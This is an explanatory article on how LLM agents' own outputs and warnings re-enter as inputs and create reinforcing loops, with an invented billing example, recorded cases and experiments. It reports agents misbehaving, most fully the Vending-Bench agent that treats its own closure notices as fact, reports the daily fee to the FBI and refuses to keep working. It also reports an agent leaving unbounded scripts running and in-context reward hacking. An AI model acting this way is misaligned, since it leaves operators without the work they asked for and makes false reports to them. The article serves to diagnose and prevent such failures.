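# Feedback loops in LLM agents: how a system's own warnings return as inputs, and how to find and break the cycle

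## How an agent's output returns as its input

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is a larger program that uses an LLM to work on a task over many steps, such as searching the web, editing files or sending messages, with the result of each step feeding into the next. Most agents have several components that read and write shared text, such as a planner, a monitor and a summariser. A feedback loop exists wherever text that one component writes later returns to the system as input, either directly or through other components. Agents depend on such loops to carry out tasks. Problems can start when the returning text is a warning, meaning any report of a fault, risk, doubt or correction, and a component treats it as new evidence.

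### What a model call is

A model call is a single request in which a program sends text to the model and gets text back. Everything the program sends in that call is the context, which has a maximum size measured in tokens (fragments of text, often a word or less). The model keeps nothing of the exchange after it replies. Training fixed its internal numbers, and a call does not change them.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, shows how a model's output becomes part of its input. In one example, the first request contains a 12-token greeting, and the model replies "Hello!" The second request totals 30 tokens and contains three messages: the original greeting, the model's "Hello!" and a new question asking for a description of LLMs. The guide adds that developers can write the earlier replies themselves, so a reply's place in the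 history doesn't prove who wrote it.

OpenAI likewise describes each text request as "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. The earlier text still goes into the model, though, and OpenAI bills for all of it as input on every new call in a chain. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes the arrangement as a function that takes a message and a history and returns a response and a longer history. The user sees only the message and the response.

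If an agent appears to remember something, ordinary code has put it into the context. This code is the scaffold, the program around the model that builds its inputs, runs its tools and stores its outputs. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) uses the word in this sense and points out that many systems in production are a model plus a scaffold. Kellogg's *Strix the Stateful Agent* quotes this principle from the instructions of Strix, a hobbyist's assistant: "You don’t carry state — the prompt does." The scaffold rebuilds Strix's context for every message and includes the last 40 entries of a journal that Strix itself writes.

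*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the bare mathematical form. If *a*ₜ is the text at step *t* and *P* is the template that wraps it in instructions, then

*a*ₜ₊₁ = LLM(*P*(*a*ₜ)).

In a direct loop, each output becomes the next input. A composite loop has several calls with different templates between one round and the next. For example, one call drafts, another criticises and a third revises, so the critic's text reaches the next draft only through the reviser's text. Re-entry means that a component's output returns as part of its own later input, whether directly or through other calls.

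### The routes of re-entry

An agent's output returns as input most directly through the message history. The scaffold appends each reply to a list and sends the whole list with the next call. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an example from a project named bisheng. Its code calls the model, and if the reply requests a web search, the code adds the reply and a tool message to the list, then calls the model again with the longer list. It repeats this as long as the replies request tools.

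A log is a file to which components append lines about what has happened. It is often created for people to read, but once a component reads it, the log becomes a route for output to return as input. *L3M* (2026), a design for self-extending agents, makes the log the agent's only memory of its sessions, yet some records, such as token counts, stay in the log and never reach the model. A designer can therefore log a line without feeding it back to the model.

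*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tests what can happen when an agent's log lines return as its input. One model kept a memory of who had permission to do what in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance, and a second model acted on requests using only that memory. After each request, the experimenters added a log line stating the second model's decision, and the first model used it to update the memory. Over three rounds, the memory-keeping models created 171 permission records that cited only those lines. A control group, which received equally frequent but empty notices, produced 4. In nearly all the failures that came in through a log line, the memory-keeping model turned a record that the system had escalated, declined or ordered something into a grant of permission. The lines recorded decisions, not warnings, so the experiment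 is indirect evidence about warnings, but in both cases the system mistakes its own output for evidence about the world.

An agent's output also returns as input through compaction, the usual remedy when a long run outgrows the context. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes compaction as replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary that the model writes. Waites set the threshold so low that one message triggered compaction, then asked the agent whether it had undergone compaction. The agent said no, and when asked about the summary in its context, it attributed the text to "the system", as a kind of briefing. Adding one line that stated the number of compactions was enough to correct the answer. This single conversation with one agent cannot show how common the mistake is, but it does show that a summary carries no mark of its origin unless the scaffold supplies one. With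 OpenAI's version, a developer cannot check the text either, because the compacted item is encrypted and not meant for human readers.

Memory files carry text across sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with an empty context and then loads, among other things, notes that Claude wrote for itself in earlier sessions. It loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index file, whichever is less. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period, but the notes stay until the user or Claude edits or deletes them, so a note can remain after the record of what prompted it is gone.

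An agent's output can also return through another agent's message, often in combination with the other routes. In Strix, a subagent checks the main agent's behaviour after every message it sends. If the subagent finds unwanted behaviour, such as idle questions that only prolong the chat, it inserts a message into the main agent's input, and the main agent may then rewrite its stored memory. Kellogg (2026), in *Viable Systems*, presents this as a way to hold the agent to its values. A correction that arrives once as a message can then return as memory in every later context.

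*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) argues that any cache, scratch directory or memory service that several agents share is a communication channel by default. In its experiments, when an agent saw another agent's entry in a listing, it went on to read that entry 98% of the time. The figure is less surprising because the task had named the variable the agents were looking up, but nobody had described the shared store to them as a place for messages.

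The last route runs outside the scaffold. An agent's actions change its environment, and *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes how new observations come back as inputs to later decisions. Suppose an agent restarts a slow server, the restart causes an outage, and a monitor reports it. The report is accurate, but no stored text connects it to the restart, so deleting logs or memory files would not remove this route. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this return of outcomes as part of what makes a system an agent, so a designer cannot simply remove it.

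### Reinforcing and balancing loops

In a reinforcing loop, more of something now causes more of it later, while in a balancing loop it causes less, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. Strix is designed to have one of each. In the balancing loop, more idle questions are meant to lead to more corrections from the checking subagent, which lead to fewer idle questions. In the reinforcing loop, Strix records its successes in a file, and the scaffold puts the last seven days of them into its context in the hope that they encourage more successes. Kellogg says this "may" reinforce good behaviour, but admits to difficulty in getting signals of this kind to work.

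The same wiring can produce a balancing or a reinforcing loop, depending on what a warning leads to. The loop is balancing if the warning leads a component to repair the fault, which removes the cause of the warning, and reinforcing if it leads only to another warning.

A loop may also do neither to any noticeable degree. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) reports a test in which agents shared a store of beliefs while outside feeds supplied them with some falsehoods. The experimenters then stopped the agents from reading the store. For one family of closed models, the number of statements the agents put forward in each configuration fell from 8.3 to 2.2, so about three quarters of their statements had followed a read. But the number of false entries written to the store only fell from 28 to 27. The circulating text mostly added agreement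 to falsehoods that the feeds had already supplied. The study leaves open whether that agreement would do more damage where the rule for accepting a claim counts its supporters. This matters here because a planner that takes three warnings more seriously than one follows such a rule.

### A run that never stops and a signal that grows

People often describe an agent as "stuck in a loop" when it has either of two failures. The first is endless running, which Hou and colleagues study. They use "infinite agentic loop" to mean a feedback path that keeps triggering model calls, tool calls or handoffs between agents with no effective stopping condition. Such a loop lacks a bound, which is a fixed limit on repetition such as a maximum number of turns, retries, seconds or tokens. The second failure is amplification, in which a signal grows with each pass through the cycle.

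An agent can run endlessly without any amplification. Suppose an agent checks every minute whether a job has finished, but the job has died. Each check overwrites a single status line with the word "pending". The agent will run until someone stops it, and there will never be more than one line to read. The bisheng code is a less clear example because its message list grows with every pass, which increases cost and delay. But the added search requests don't strengthen the alarm, and nothing in the code makes one warning produce two.

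Amplification can also occur in runs that all finish on time. The experiment by Cerruti and colleagues had three rounds, so a limit of, say, twenty turns would never have been reached, but harm still accumulated from round to round. Writing the decisions back once had no effect. By the third round, the system was carrying out legitimate requests at a rate 14.3 percentage points below the control, with the largest drop in cybersecurity and none in finance. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three points, so most of the harm was legitimate work left undone.

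Per-run turn limits miss even more in agents that run on a schedule. Strix wakes every two hours, and each run can stay well within any turn limit, but its journal carries over from one run to the next. If a signal grew through the journal, it would grow across runs, and a limit on each run would not catch it.

### A constructed example: watcher, summariser and planner

The following system and everything it writes are invented. An agent sends a shop's orders to an outside billing service in batches of 50, through the service's API (the interface other programs use to call it). Every ten minutes, starting at 10:05, three components run in turn. Each reads the last ten minutes of a shared log.

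- The watcher writes one warning to the log for each recent line that reports a fault, a risk or a precaution.
- The summariser replaces a short state note with a new one. It keeps faults and warnings and leaves out routine successes.
- The planner reads the note and the log. For each active warning it takes one inexpensive precaution, and it logs the reason.

The trigger is a single call that fails at 10:01 and succeeds on a retry a minute later.

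| Line | Time | Writer | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:01 | billing client | Order 481 failed: timeout |
| 2 | 10:02 | billing client | Order 481 accepted on retry |
| 3 | 10:05 | watcher | WARNING: billing call failed for order 481 |
| 4 | 10:06 | planner | Cut batches to 25 orders, because billing may be unreliable |
| 5 | 10:09 | billing client | Batch of 25 orders accepted |
| 6 | 10:15 | watcher | WARNING: billing failure reported at 10:05 |
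| 7 | 10:15 | watcher | WARNING: batches cut, billing unreliable |
| 8 | 10:16 | planner | Added a status check before each batch, because of reported billing failure |
| 9 | 10:16 | planner | Postponed refunds, because billing is unreliable |

In the first cycle, the watcher finds lines 1 and 2 and writes line 3 because line 1 reports a fault. The summariser then produces the note "Billing: one failed call, one active warning." It leaves out the successful retry as routine. The planner reads the note, halves the batch size because of the active warning, and gives that reason in line 4. So far the system has responded to a real event, though a little late and a little cautiously.

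By the second cycle, lines 1 and 2 are more than ten minutes old, so the watcher reads only lines 3, 4 and 5. Line 5 is the only news from the billing service, and it is good. But line 3 reports a fault and line 4 a precaution, so the watcher writes lines 6 and 7. Line 6 repeats the watcher's own warning, which it read in the log. Line 7 comes from the same warning, but through the summariser's note and the planner's reason, and it drops the "may be" of line 4. The new note reads "Billing: two active warnings, problem continuing since 10:05, batches reduced." The planner finds two warnings and takes two precautions, in lines 8 and 9.

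Each rule makes sense on its own. The watcher reads every component's lines because any component, including the planner, can fail. It writes a separate warning for each line because merging warnings could hide a second fault. A successful retry does not cancel the warning, since a brief timeout is sometimes the first sign of a larger failure. The summariser has little room, and readers of its note most need to know about faults. The planner takes small precautions because they do less harm than lost orders, and it logs its reasons so that people can later find out why the agent acted as it did. Strix kept a log of errors, decisions and reasons for that purpose, and Kellogg calls it extremely helpful.

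All three rules rely on the assumption that each report of trouble in the log comes from somebody who looked at the billing service, but no component checks this. The assumption was true of line 1 but is false of lines 6 to 9, which are the reports of trouble the watcher will find at 10:25.

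## Recorded cases of loops made from reasonable parts

The billing system is invented, but developers and researchers have described real agents in which text returning as input kept a loop going. Sometimes the text was ordinary messages or questions, and sometimes it was a false belief or a warning. The evidence ranges from published excerpts of a run to one developer's recollection.

### Messages and questions that came back

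*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to make six agents fail. The agents had email accounts, file storage, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. When two of them seemed to be answering each other without end, their owner panicked and took one, Flux, offline. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them writing. After this false alarm, the team tried four ways of producing a real loop.

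The researchers first asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, waited about three minutes and stopped. Next they asked Ash to write the time of its last check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check would change the file. The watcher in the billing example has the same problem because it writes to the log it reads. Ash handed the job to two background scripts, neither of which had a stopping condition, and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but left the two scripts running.

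In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Discord tagged Flux's messages with Flux's own user ID, and when Flux read them back, it took them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code to compare itself with the supposed twin. Ash described the mistake accurately but did not step in, and Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes. Waites had corrected an agent's mistake about its own summary by adding one line of information, but Flux had a correct label on every message and still drew the wrong conclusion. A record of who wrote a text therefore helps only if the reader interprets it correctly.

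On their fourth attempt, the researchers started a lasting exchange between Ash and Flux by telling them to answer each other's messages, each time with some thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, or under 7,000 a day. The agents designed a coordination protocol without being asked, and Flux scheduled a job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. Shapira and colleagues treat the exchange as a waste of resources that an outsider could inflict on an agent's owner, which seems right. It is weak evidence that agents fall into loops unprompted, because the instruction required a reply to every message and set no limit on how long the exchange could continue.

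Teeple's *The Three Ways Persistent Agents Die Slowly* describes a loop that formed without anyone setting it up. The agent explores subjects on its own and stores what it learns. Each exploration ends with a list of open questions, which the agent records as gaps in its knowledge, and these gaps help decide what it explores next. This is a sensible way to direct exploration, but exploring a subject mostly raises further questions about that same subject. During the first soak test, a long run meant to expose slow faults, the agent explored the same domain twelve times in a row.

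The measures Teeple was watching showed coherent, good-quality work while the range of domains collapsed and the clustering of concepts tripled. Teeple argues that an agent stuck in one domain can produce better-looking work than one that explores widely, which would make quality scores a poor way to detect this fault. The agent's records showed its topics starting to cluster around related concepts before it locked onto a single domain, but nothing raised an alert about this early sign.

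Teeple added a gate, and the next autonomous run broke the pattern. The result is encouraging, but it rests on one run before the change and one after, with no published data and no description of how the gate decides. A different starting topic might also have broken the pattern. The account is therefore more useful for describing the mechanism than for testing a remedy. It also shows that a reinforcing loop can consist entirely of good work, with no errors or warnings.

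### A critic that read the player's context

The Gemini Plays Pokémon scaffold had a component for catching errors that helped some errors persist. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built the scaffold in 2025 so that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could play the adventure game Pokémon Blue on a live stream. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes how the scaffold works.

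The player is an instance of Gemini that receives information from the game's memory as text and chooses which buttons to press. It keeps three main goals and several lesser ones, such as contingency plans. Every 100 turns, a summary replaces the recorded actions in the context. Every 1,000 turns, the scaffold compresses the summaries again. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini reads the same context as the player, criticises its performance and tries to point out hallucinations (things the model has made up).

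The game takes hundreds of hours, so the player needs summaries to stay within its context and goals to stay on course. A critic might notice what the player has missed, but it receives no information that the player lacks. If a false statement about the game has entered the goals or a summary, the critic receives it too and may well judge the player's moves by it.

In the best-known example, Gemini was playing Pokémon Blue, where a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants a special item called TEA, which does not exist in the original. Gemini concluded several times that it needed the TEA, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to hand it over. The false belief came from the model's training, where the two versions of the game had become mixed up, but the loop helps explain why it lasted. Google attributes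 fixations of this kind to both the way the agent set goals and the critic, and describes them as "not an uncommon occurrence".

The worst form is what Google calls context poisoning, in which false information about the state of the game spreads to many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summaries. It can take a very long time to undo, because correcting one part leaves the false statement in the others, and the model can keep repeating it and pursuing impossible or irrelevant goals. At one point the agent planned to walk into a house and out again, hoping this would make the guard move. At other times it deliberately let its whole team faint, which returned it to the last healing centre at the cost of half its money, when it could have walked out.

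Google also describes "agent panic". When the team's health or its supply of moves ran low, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it must heal or escape. Its reasoning then seemed to get worse, and it sometimes stopped using its route-finding tool altogether. This happened often enough for viewers of the stream to notice. Observation alone can't distinguish between two explanations. The repetition may be a loop of warnings, since each one stays in the model's context as it writes the next. It may also be a response to a continuing danger, since the team's health really was low and the scaffold kept supplying that fact from the game's memory. In that case, the difficult situation could account for both the alarm and the poor reasoning.

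For the second full run, Zhang told the model to play as someone completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. The agent then avoided several of the hallucinations that came from other Pokémon games, though Google suspects that the instruction also deprived it of useful knowledge in a few critical places. The instruction reduced the number of false beliefs but didn't change how they returned to the context. The second run took 406.5 hours, against 813 for the first. This difference is weak evidence about loops, because Zhang was still building the scaffold during the first run and used a newer version of the model for the second. The developer's post *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* introduces a later race on the stream, but that race compared two models on a different game, so it doesn't test the critic either. A direct test would run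 the same model with and without the critic and measure how long each false belief lasted.

### An alarm built on the agent's own announcements

The false belief in Pokémon mostly wasted time, but one in a simulated business led an agent to raise a series of alarms, some of them based on earlier ones. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models the job of running a vending machine. The main agent orders stock by email, researches products and watches its bank balance. A sub-agent, standing in for a person on site, fills the machine and collects the cash. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, and the simulation ends early if it fails to pay for ten days in a row. At each step the scaffold gives the model the last 30,000 tokens of its history, including its own emails. The model can also keep notes in three kinds of database.

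The shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted about 18 simulated days and 1,076 messages. A supplier had confirmed an order and given an expected delivery date. The trouble began when the agent assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived, although a delivery could come later in the day. It told the sub-agent to fill the machine, and the sub-agent correctly reported that the items weren't in stock. The agent also misremembered the rules and thought the business would fail after ten days without sales.

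At message 190 the agent searched the web for emergency contacts at a vending machine company, including the chief executive. At message 193 it wrote to an "Executive Team" about a critical system failure and said it had tried every other channel without a response. No such team existed in the simulation. At message 245 it sent a final notice that the business was about to close.

The simulation had no way to close a business, so it kept charging the daily fee of $2. At message 311 the agent wrote to "All Departments" to report unauthorised charges. As evidence, it listed the official termination of the business on 15 February and the closure notices it had sent. The business had been terminated only in those notices, but the agent treated its own announcement as fact, so an ordinary fee looked suspicious. By message 359 it was reporting the fee to the FBI as a cyber financial crime.

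From then on the agent refused to work. Whenever the model replies without using a tool, the scaffold sends a fixed reminder to continue its mission. At message 391 the agent replied that the business was dead and that only crimes were occurring. At message 411 it wrote a mock entry in a federal crime database that classed attempts to continue the mission as possible criminal activity, so the reminder itself now counted as part of the offence. The same entry listed $24 as stolen and $476 as still at risk, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. At message 430 the agent declared the business impossible under the laws of physics. At message 471 it described its own silence, and its last message was empty.

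This is the clearest case here of a warning returning as evidence, because in message 311 the agent relies on closure notices it had sent earlier. The case does not show how much of the escalation came from those notices, since the fee and the reminders kept arriving from outside and would have put pressure even on an agent that had never seen its own emails. The scaffold was also not enough to cause the failure by itself. With the same setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in three of five runs and averaged $2,217.93, more than twice the $844.05 of the one person who tried the task.

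Other runs help to distinguish escalation from repetition. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It wrote to the supplier daily, and its deadlines for legal action shrank from 30 days to one second. It eventually demanded $30,926.50, of which $30,500 was for the destruction of the business. o3-mini's worst run began with the same mistake about a delivery, but the model ended up typing the names of its tools in ordinary sentences instead of calling them. It did this for about 1,300 messages, which were nearly identical and didn't become more alarmed.

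One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, got out of its loop. At message 245 it announced that its business had failed, and for hundreds of messages it did nothing useful. It then began to write about itself as a character in a story, and had the character check the inbox. At message 1,081 it noticed that a delivery email was dated later than its attempt to stock the machine. It asked the sub-agent to restock and began selling again. The agent recovered when it read evidence it had not written itself, an email from the simulated supplier.

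Backlund and Petersson also asked whether the agents broke down because their histories had become too long. Across nine models, the day the history filled up had almost no correlation with the day sales stopped (0.167), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its history was full. But GPT-4o mini did worse when it was given more history. A longer history contains both more text to handle and more of the model's own earlier mistakes, so this experiment can't separate their effects.

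Both the models and the test have improved since then. In the new version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the business for a full simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs, which created both versions, estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. In a competitive variant, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average balance of $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). These scores measure only money, so they don't show whether newer models escalate in this way less often than older ones did.

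### A log of corrections, read at every start

The vending agent's alarms returned within a single run, but at a two-person Japanese calligraphy business, corrections returned from one session to the next. The business uses about a dozen AI roles for work such as site engineering, security and customer relations. *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) is its field report on their memory. The roles keep no memory between sessions, so each starts by loading its rules, a status file and a session-state file that serves as its working memory, and it updates the files before it finishes.

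One role's status file was supposed to hold its current focus, open tasks and blockers. Over some twenty sessions it had turned into a first-person log of the times the role had been wrong and a human had corrected it. The role loaded this file first, so every session began with a list of its recent failures. The human noticed that the role seemed hesitant and defensive, and tried to coach it out of the habit. The business thinks that the list was making the role tentative, and that the coaching made this worse because the role added each new correction to the list.

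The role suggested shortening the log to the parts that still mattered. The business rejected the idea because every session would still start with a list of failures. It also didn't trust the role to choose what to keep, since a role that has just read the log and is deep into a session is poorly placed to judge.

This rests on a broader claim that a model tends to write in the style of what it has just read. A role that reads a long journal at the start of a session will add another long entry at the end. The business had tried written rules against this, but they had no effect. It also suspects that closing entries may be poorly written because a role writes them when its context is fullest, often past 300,000 tokens, and that the next session may then imitate them. The business calls this a working theory and notes a difficulty with it, since only the role at the end of a session knows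 everything that happened in it.

The business did measure the size of the files. Nine roles were loading session-state files of 9 to 122 kilobytes at every start. Three other roles, whose files the business had already cut to a short stub, were loading 2 to 3 kilobytes. The first scan missed the 122-kilobyte file because it looked only in the folders where such files were supposed to be. The business found it by searching the whole file tree for files with that kind of content, and then checked which of them the roles loaded.

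Emptying one role's session-state file cut it to 2 kilobytes, but the role's status file, which it also loaded at every start, had meanwhile grown to 66 kilobytes and referred to 144 past sessions. Journal entries had ended up in the nearest file that had no rule for removing old ones. In the same session in which the business emptied a file, the role also confidently repeated an outdated line from the old version three times, and each time someone had to correct it from the original source.

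The business therefore set a rule for every file that a role loads at the start, specifying what should be removed from the file and when. The session-state file is now a stub that points to sources such as the version history, the searchable transcripts and the live settings, which the role consults when needed. Lasting lessons go into a separate, edited set of rules. Pruning happens at the start of a session, when the context is fresh, and the version history keeps whatever is removed.

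These remedies caused new problems. Emptying a file could destroy lessons that existed nowhere else, so one role refused to do it. Lessons now have to be moved out before a file is emptied. The business set up a temporary holding area for them, but fourteen lessons piled up in one role's file there because nobody moved them on. It then added a notice at every startup that counts the lessons still waiting. New sessions also began without information about where the work stood, so the system now works that out afresh each time.

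The business acknowledges that it argued for the harm but did not measure it. File size shows how much old text a role reads, but not how much worse the role behaves. The roles all run on a single family of models, and the AI that wrote the report was one of the roles under study. A simpler possible explanation is that the hesitant role had harder work, so it made more mistakes, received more corrections and perhaps sounded less sure of itself, whether or not it read the log. A fair test would give the same role the same work with and without the log, and have someone who didn't know which was which rate its hesitancy.

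### Agents that warned each other

Warnings can also travel between agents that both have reason to be careful. In another case from Shapira and colleagues, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, pretending to be their owner, Andy, and warned that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents recognised a likely trick and refused to cooperate. They then compared notes on Discord, where one treated the other's identical verdict as "good redundancy".

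The verdict was correct, but the second agent's opinion added almost no evidence for it. Both agents relied on Andy's Discord account to tell them who Andy was, and they sought confirmation from that same account, which an impostor would have controlled if the warning had been true. When two agents make the same check and then cite each other, one piece of evidence can be mistaken for two. Shapira and colleagues call this echo-chamber reinforcement. The planner in the billing example makes the same error when it treats two warnings about one failed call as separate evidence.

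In a related case, a researcher separately asked the agents Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira agreed. Andy later reminded both agents to check their email, and they posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. After reading Mira's summary, Doug warned that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them to probe their file systems. Mira asked Andy whether it should be more like Doug, and over several rounds the two agents settled on a more cautious policy.

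Shapira and colleagues present this as a useful kind of robustness, and it may have been. They also saw its danger, and later tested whether a false warning would spread. One researcher impersonated Ash's owner and told Ash that a made-up person was threatening to harm people. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes several members of the project were asking about the message. The warning spread, but there is no record of it coming back to Ash as confirmation. Doug and Mira did send messages back and forth, but their exchange ended in an agreement, and there is no sign that their caution kept growing afterwards.

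### Which loops carried warnings

Teeple's loop carried questions and the relay between Ash and Flux carried ordinary messages, so neither needed anyone to report a fault. In Gemini Plays Pokémon, the returning text was mainly goals and summaries. The critic's comments were warnings in the sense used here, and Google names the critic as one cause of the fixations, but it does not trace any single comment from the critic to the player and back. The three cases support the general point that sensible parts can form a reinforcing or endless loop, but they don't show that warnings multiply.

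The warnings themselves returned as inputs in three cases, which are the vending business, the log of corrections, and the exchanges between Doug and Mira. The vending trace documents this best, because the agent's own announcement appears in the evidence for its next alarm. The log of corrections comes closest to a complete cycle, from one correction to the next, but the step from reading the log to acting hesitantly is an inference. The exchanges between Doug and Mira show how one agent's warning can strengthen another's over a few rounds, and the conclusion was sound in at least the first case. Nobody counted how many new warnings each warning caused, so loop gain can't be calculated for any of the three. Nobody reran the same agents with the earlier warnings removed, either.

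## What experiments show when a model reads its own errors and warnings

Experiments can compare runs with and without the returning text, a comparison the recorded cases lack. Experimenters give a model the same task several times, change only what its history contains, and measure the difference. Most have planted wrong answers in the history, and few have studied anything like a warning.

### How a fixed model can amplify text

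A model writes each token by estimating what is likely to follow everything already in the context. If the context is full of arithmetic errors, another error is a likely continuation. When the scaffold adds that error to the context, the next one becomes more likely. The model's weights have not changed, so with a clean context it would do as well as before.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the same tendency makes examples in a prompt useful. A model that reads three questions answered in one format will usually answer a fourth in that format. Its own past answers can also act as examples, whether they are right or wrong.

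An earlier study, *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024), examined loops in which the model also had a goal. In-context reward hacking occurs when a model pursues a goal over repeated rounds of feedback and harmful side effects grow. For example, an assistant that keeps rewriting its posts to attract attention may make them more toxic each time. In the study, side effects grew with the number of rounds, both when the model refined its outputs and when it changed its general approach. Better prompts and larger models did not solve the problem, so Pan and colleagues urged developers to test models over more rounds. Several later experiments removed the goal to test the effect of wrong text in the context by itself.

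### Separating errors from length

A long history might harm a model's work simply because it is long. To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several common words. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and reported the running total, without writing out any reasoning. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Even so, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

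If a model gets each step right with a constant probability *p*, its chance of getting *t* steps right in a row is *p*ᵗ. At 99% per step, that chance falls to one half after about 69 steps. But the accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on, so *p* was not constant.

To find out why, the experimenters replaced the model's past answers with made-up ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every past answer is right, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from the length of the conversation. Since the length stays at 100 turns, any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the errors. A turn counted as correct if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an inherited mistake did not count twice.

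Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in that history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further loss self-conditioning. Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length but not the effect of errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have over 200 billion parameters (the internal numbers set by training), were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they still got worse as it filled with mistakes.

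Adding numbers is very different from running a business, so the same team also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent tests. They judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of the failures in GAIA (research questions), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates are based on reading, with no comparison runs, and the team admits that people can often disagree about whether a step in such a task was correct.

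### What repetition adds

Two warnings about one failed call give a planner the same claim twice, so it matters whether repeating a claim increases its effect. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They placed the same wrong answer in a model's history between one and ten times and left it uncorrected. Performance fell by 10 to 42% after one copy of the wrong answer and by 24 to 62% after five.

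Wrong answers in the history also reduced the accuracy of larger models, by an average of 37% on questions about shapes across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy on coding problems fell by 36% after five wrong turns. Each model was given only coding problems it had already failed once, so that figure is weak evidence about work a model normally does well. In a separate test on smaller models, though, a model's initial accuracy on a question poorly predicted whether it would resist the planted answer.

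The models often copied the mistake itself. On difficult four-option science questions, the experimenters counted how many of the wrong answers matched the planted one. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give a match a third of the time. After ten copies, the share of matches was at least 75% for all seven open models in this test and above 98% for two of them. The planted answer was a wrong option chosen at random, so the models were not just making mistakes they already tended to make.

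The models' answers also became more uniform. The experimenters asked each question 50 times and measured the spread of answers as entropy, which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 2 if it chooses all four options equally often. For Gemma2-9B, entropy fell from 0.86 with no planted answer to 0.20 after five copies and to 0 after ten. Nam and colleagues describe this as rising confidence, though the models did not have to state how sure they were. The spread also narrowed when the planted answer was correct. So once a model has read an earlier answer, its later agreement with that answer is weak evidence that the answer is right.

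It is less clear whether a model gives special weight to text presented as its own. On controversial claims, the three large models switched sides in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, and in 18% when it appeared as the user's opinion. In coding, however, a wrong suggestion from the user did more harm than mistakes presented as the model's own.

### When the model knows the text is wrong

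In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested two possible fixes, telling the model which text is wrong and asking it to check. They gave 11 models one or two incorrect draft solutions along with each problem and told them to verify each draft before writing their own answer. The tests covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles, though the three commercial models took only the mathematics tests. The drafts came from strong open models, on problems that those models solved only some of the time.

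Accuracy usually fell by 10 to 20 percentage points on the mathematics tests, but the losses varied widely between models. This table shows some of Cheng and colleagues' results on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, as percentages of correct answers.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
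| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The two commercial models in the table lost only a few points, and some of that loss may be chance because the test had just 13 problems. Stronger models have since replaced both, and this experiment can't show how the newer ones would do.

A wrong draft also shaped the answers that followed. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Each answer can be drawn as a tree of operations, so the experimenters could count how many changes it takes to turn one answer into another. Answers written after reading a wrong draft were closer to that draft than answers written without it. The models reused part of the draft's structure even though they were told to check it.

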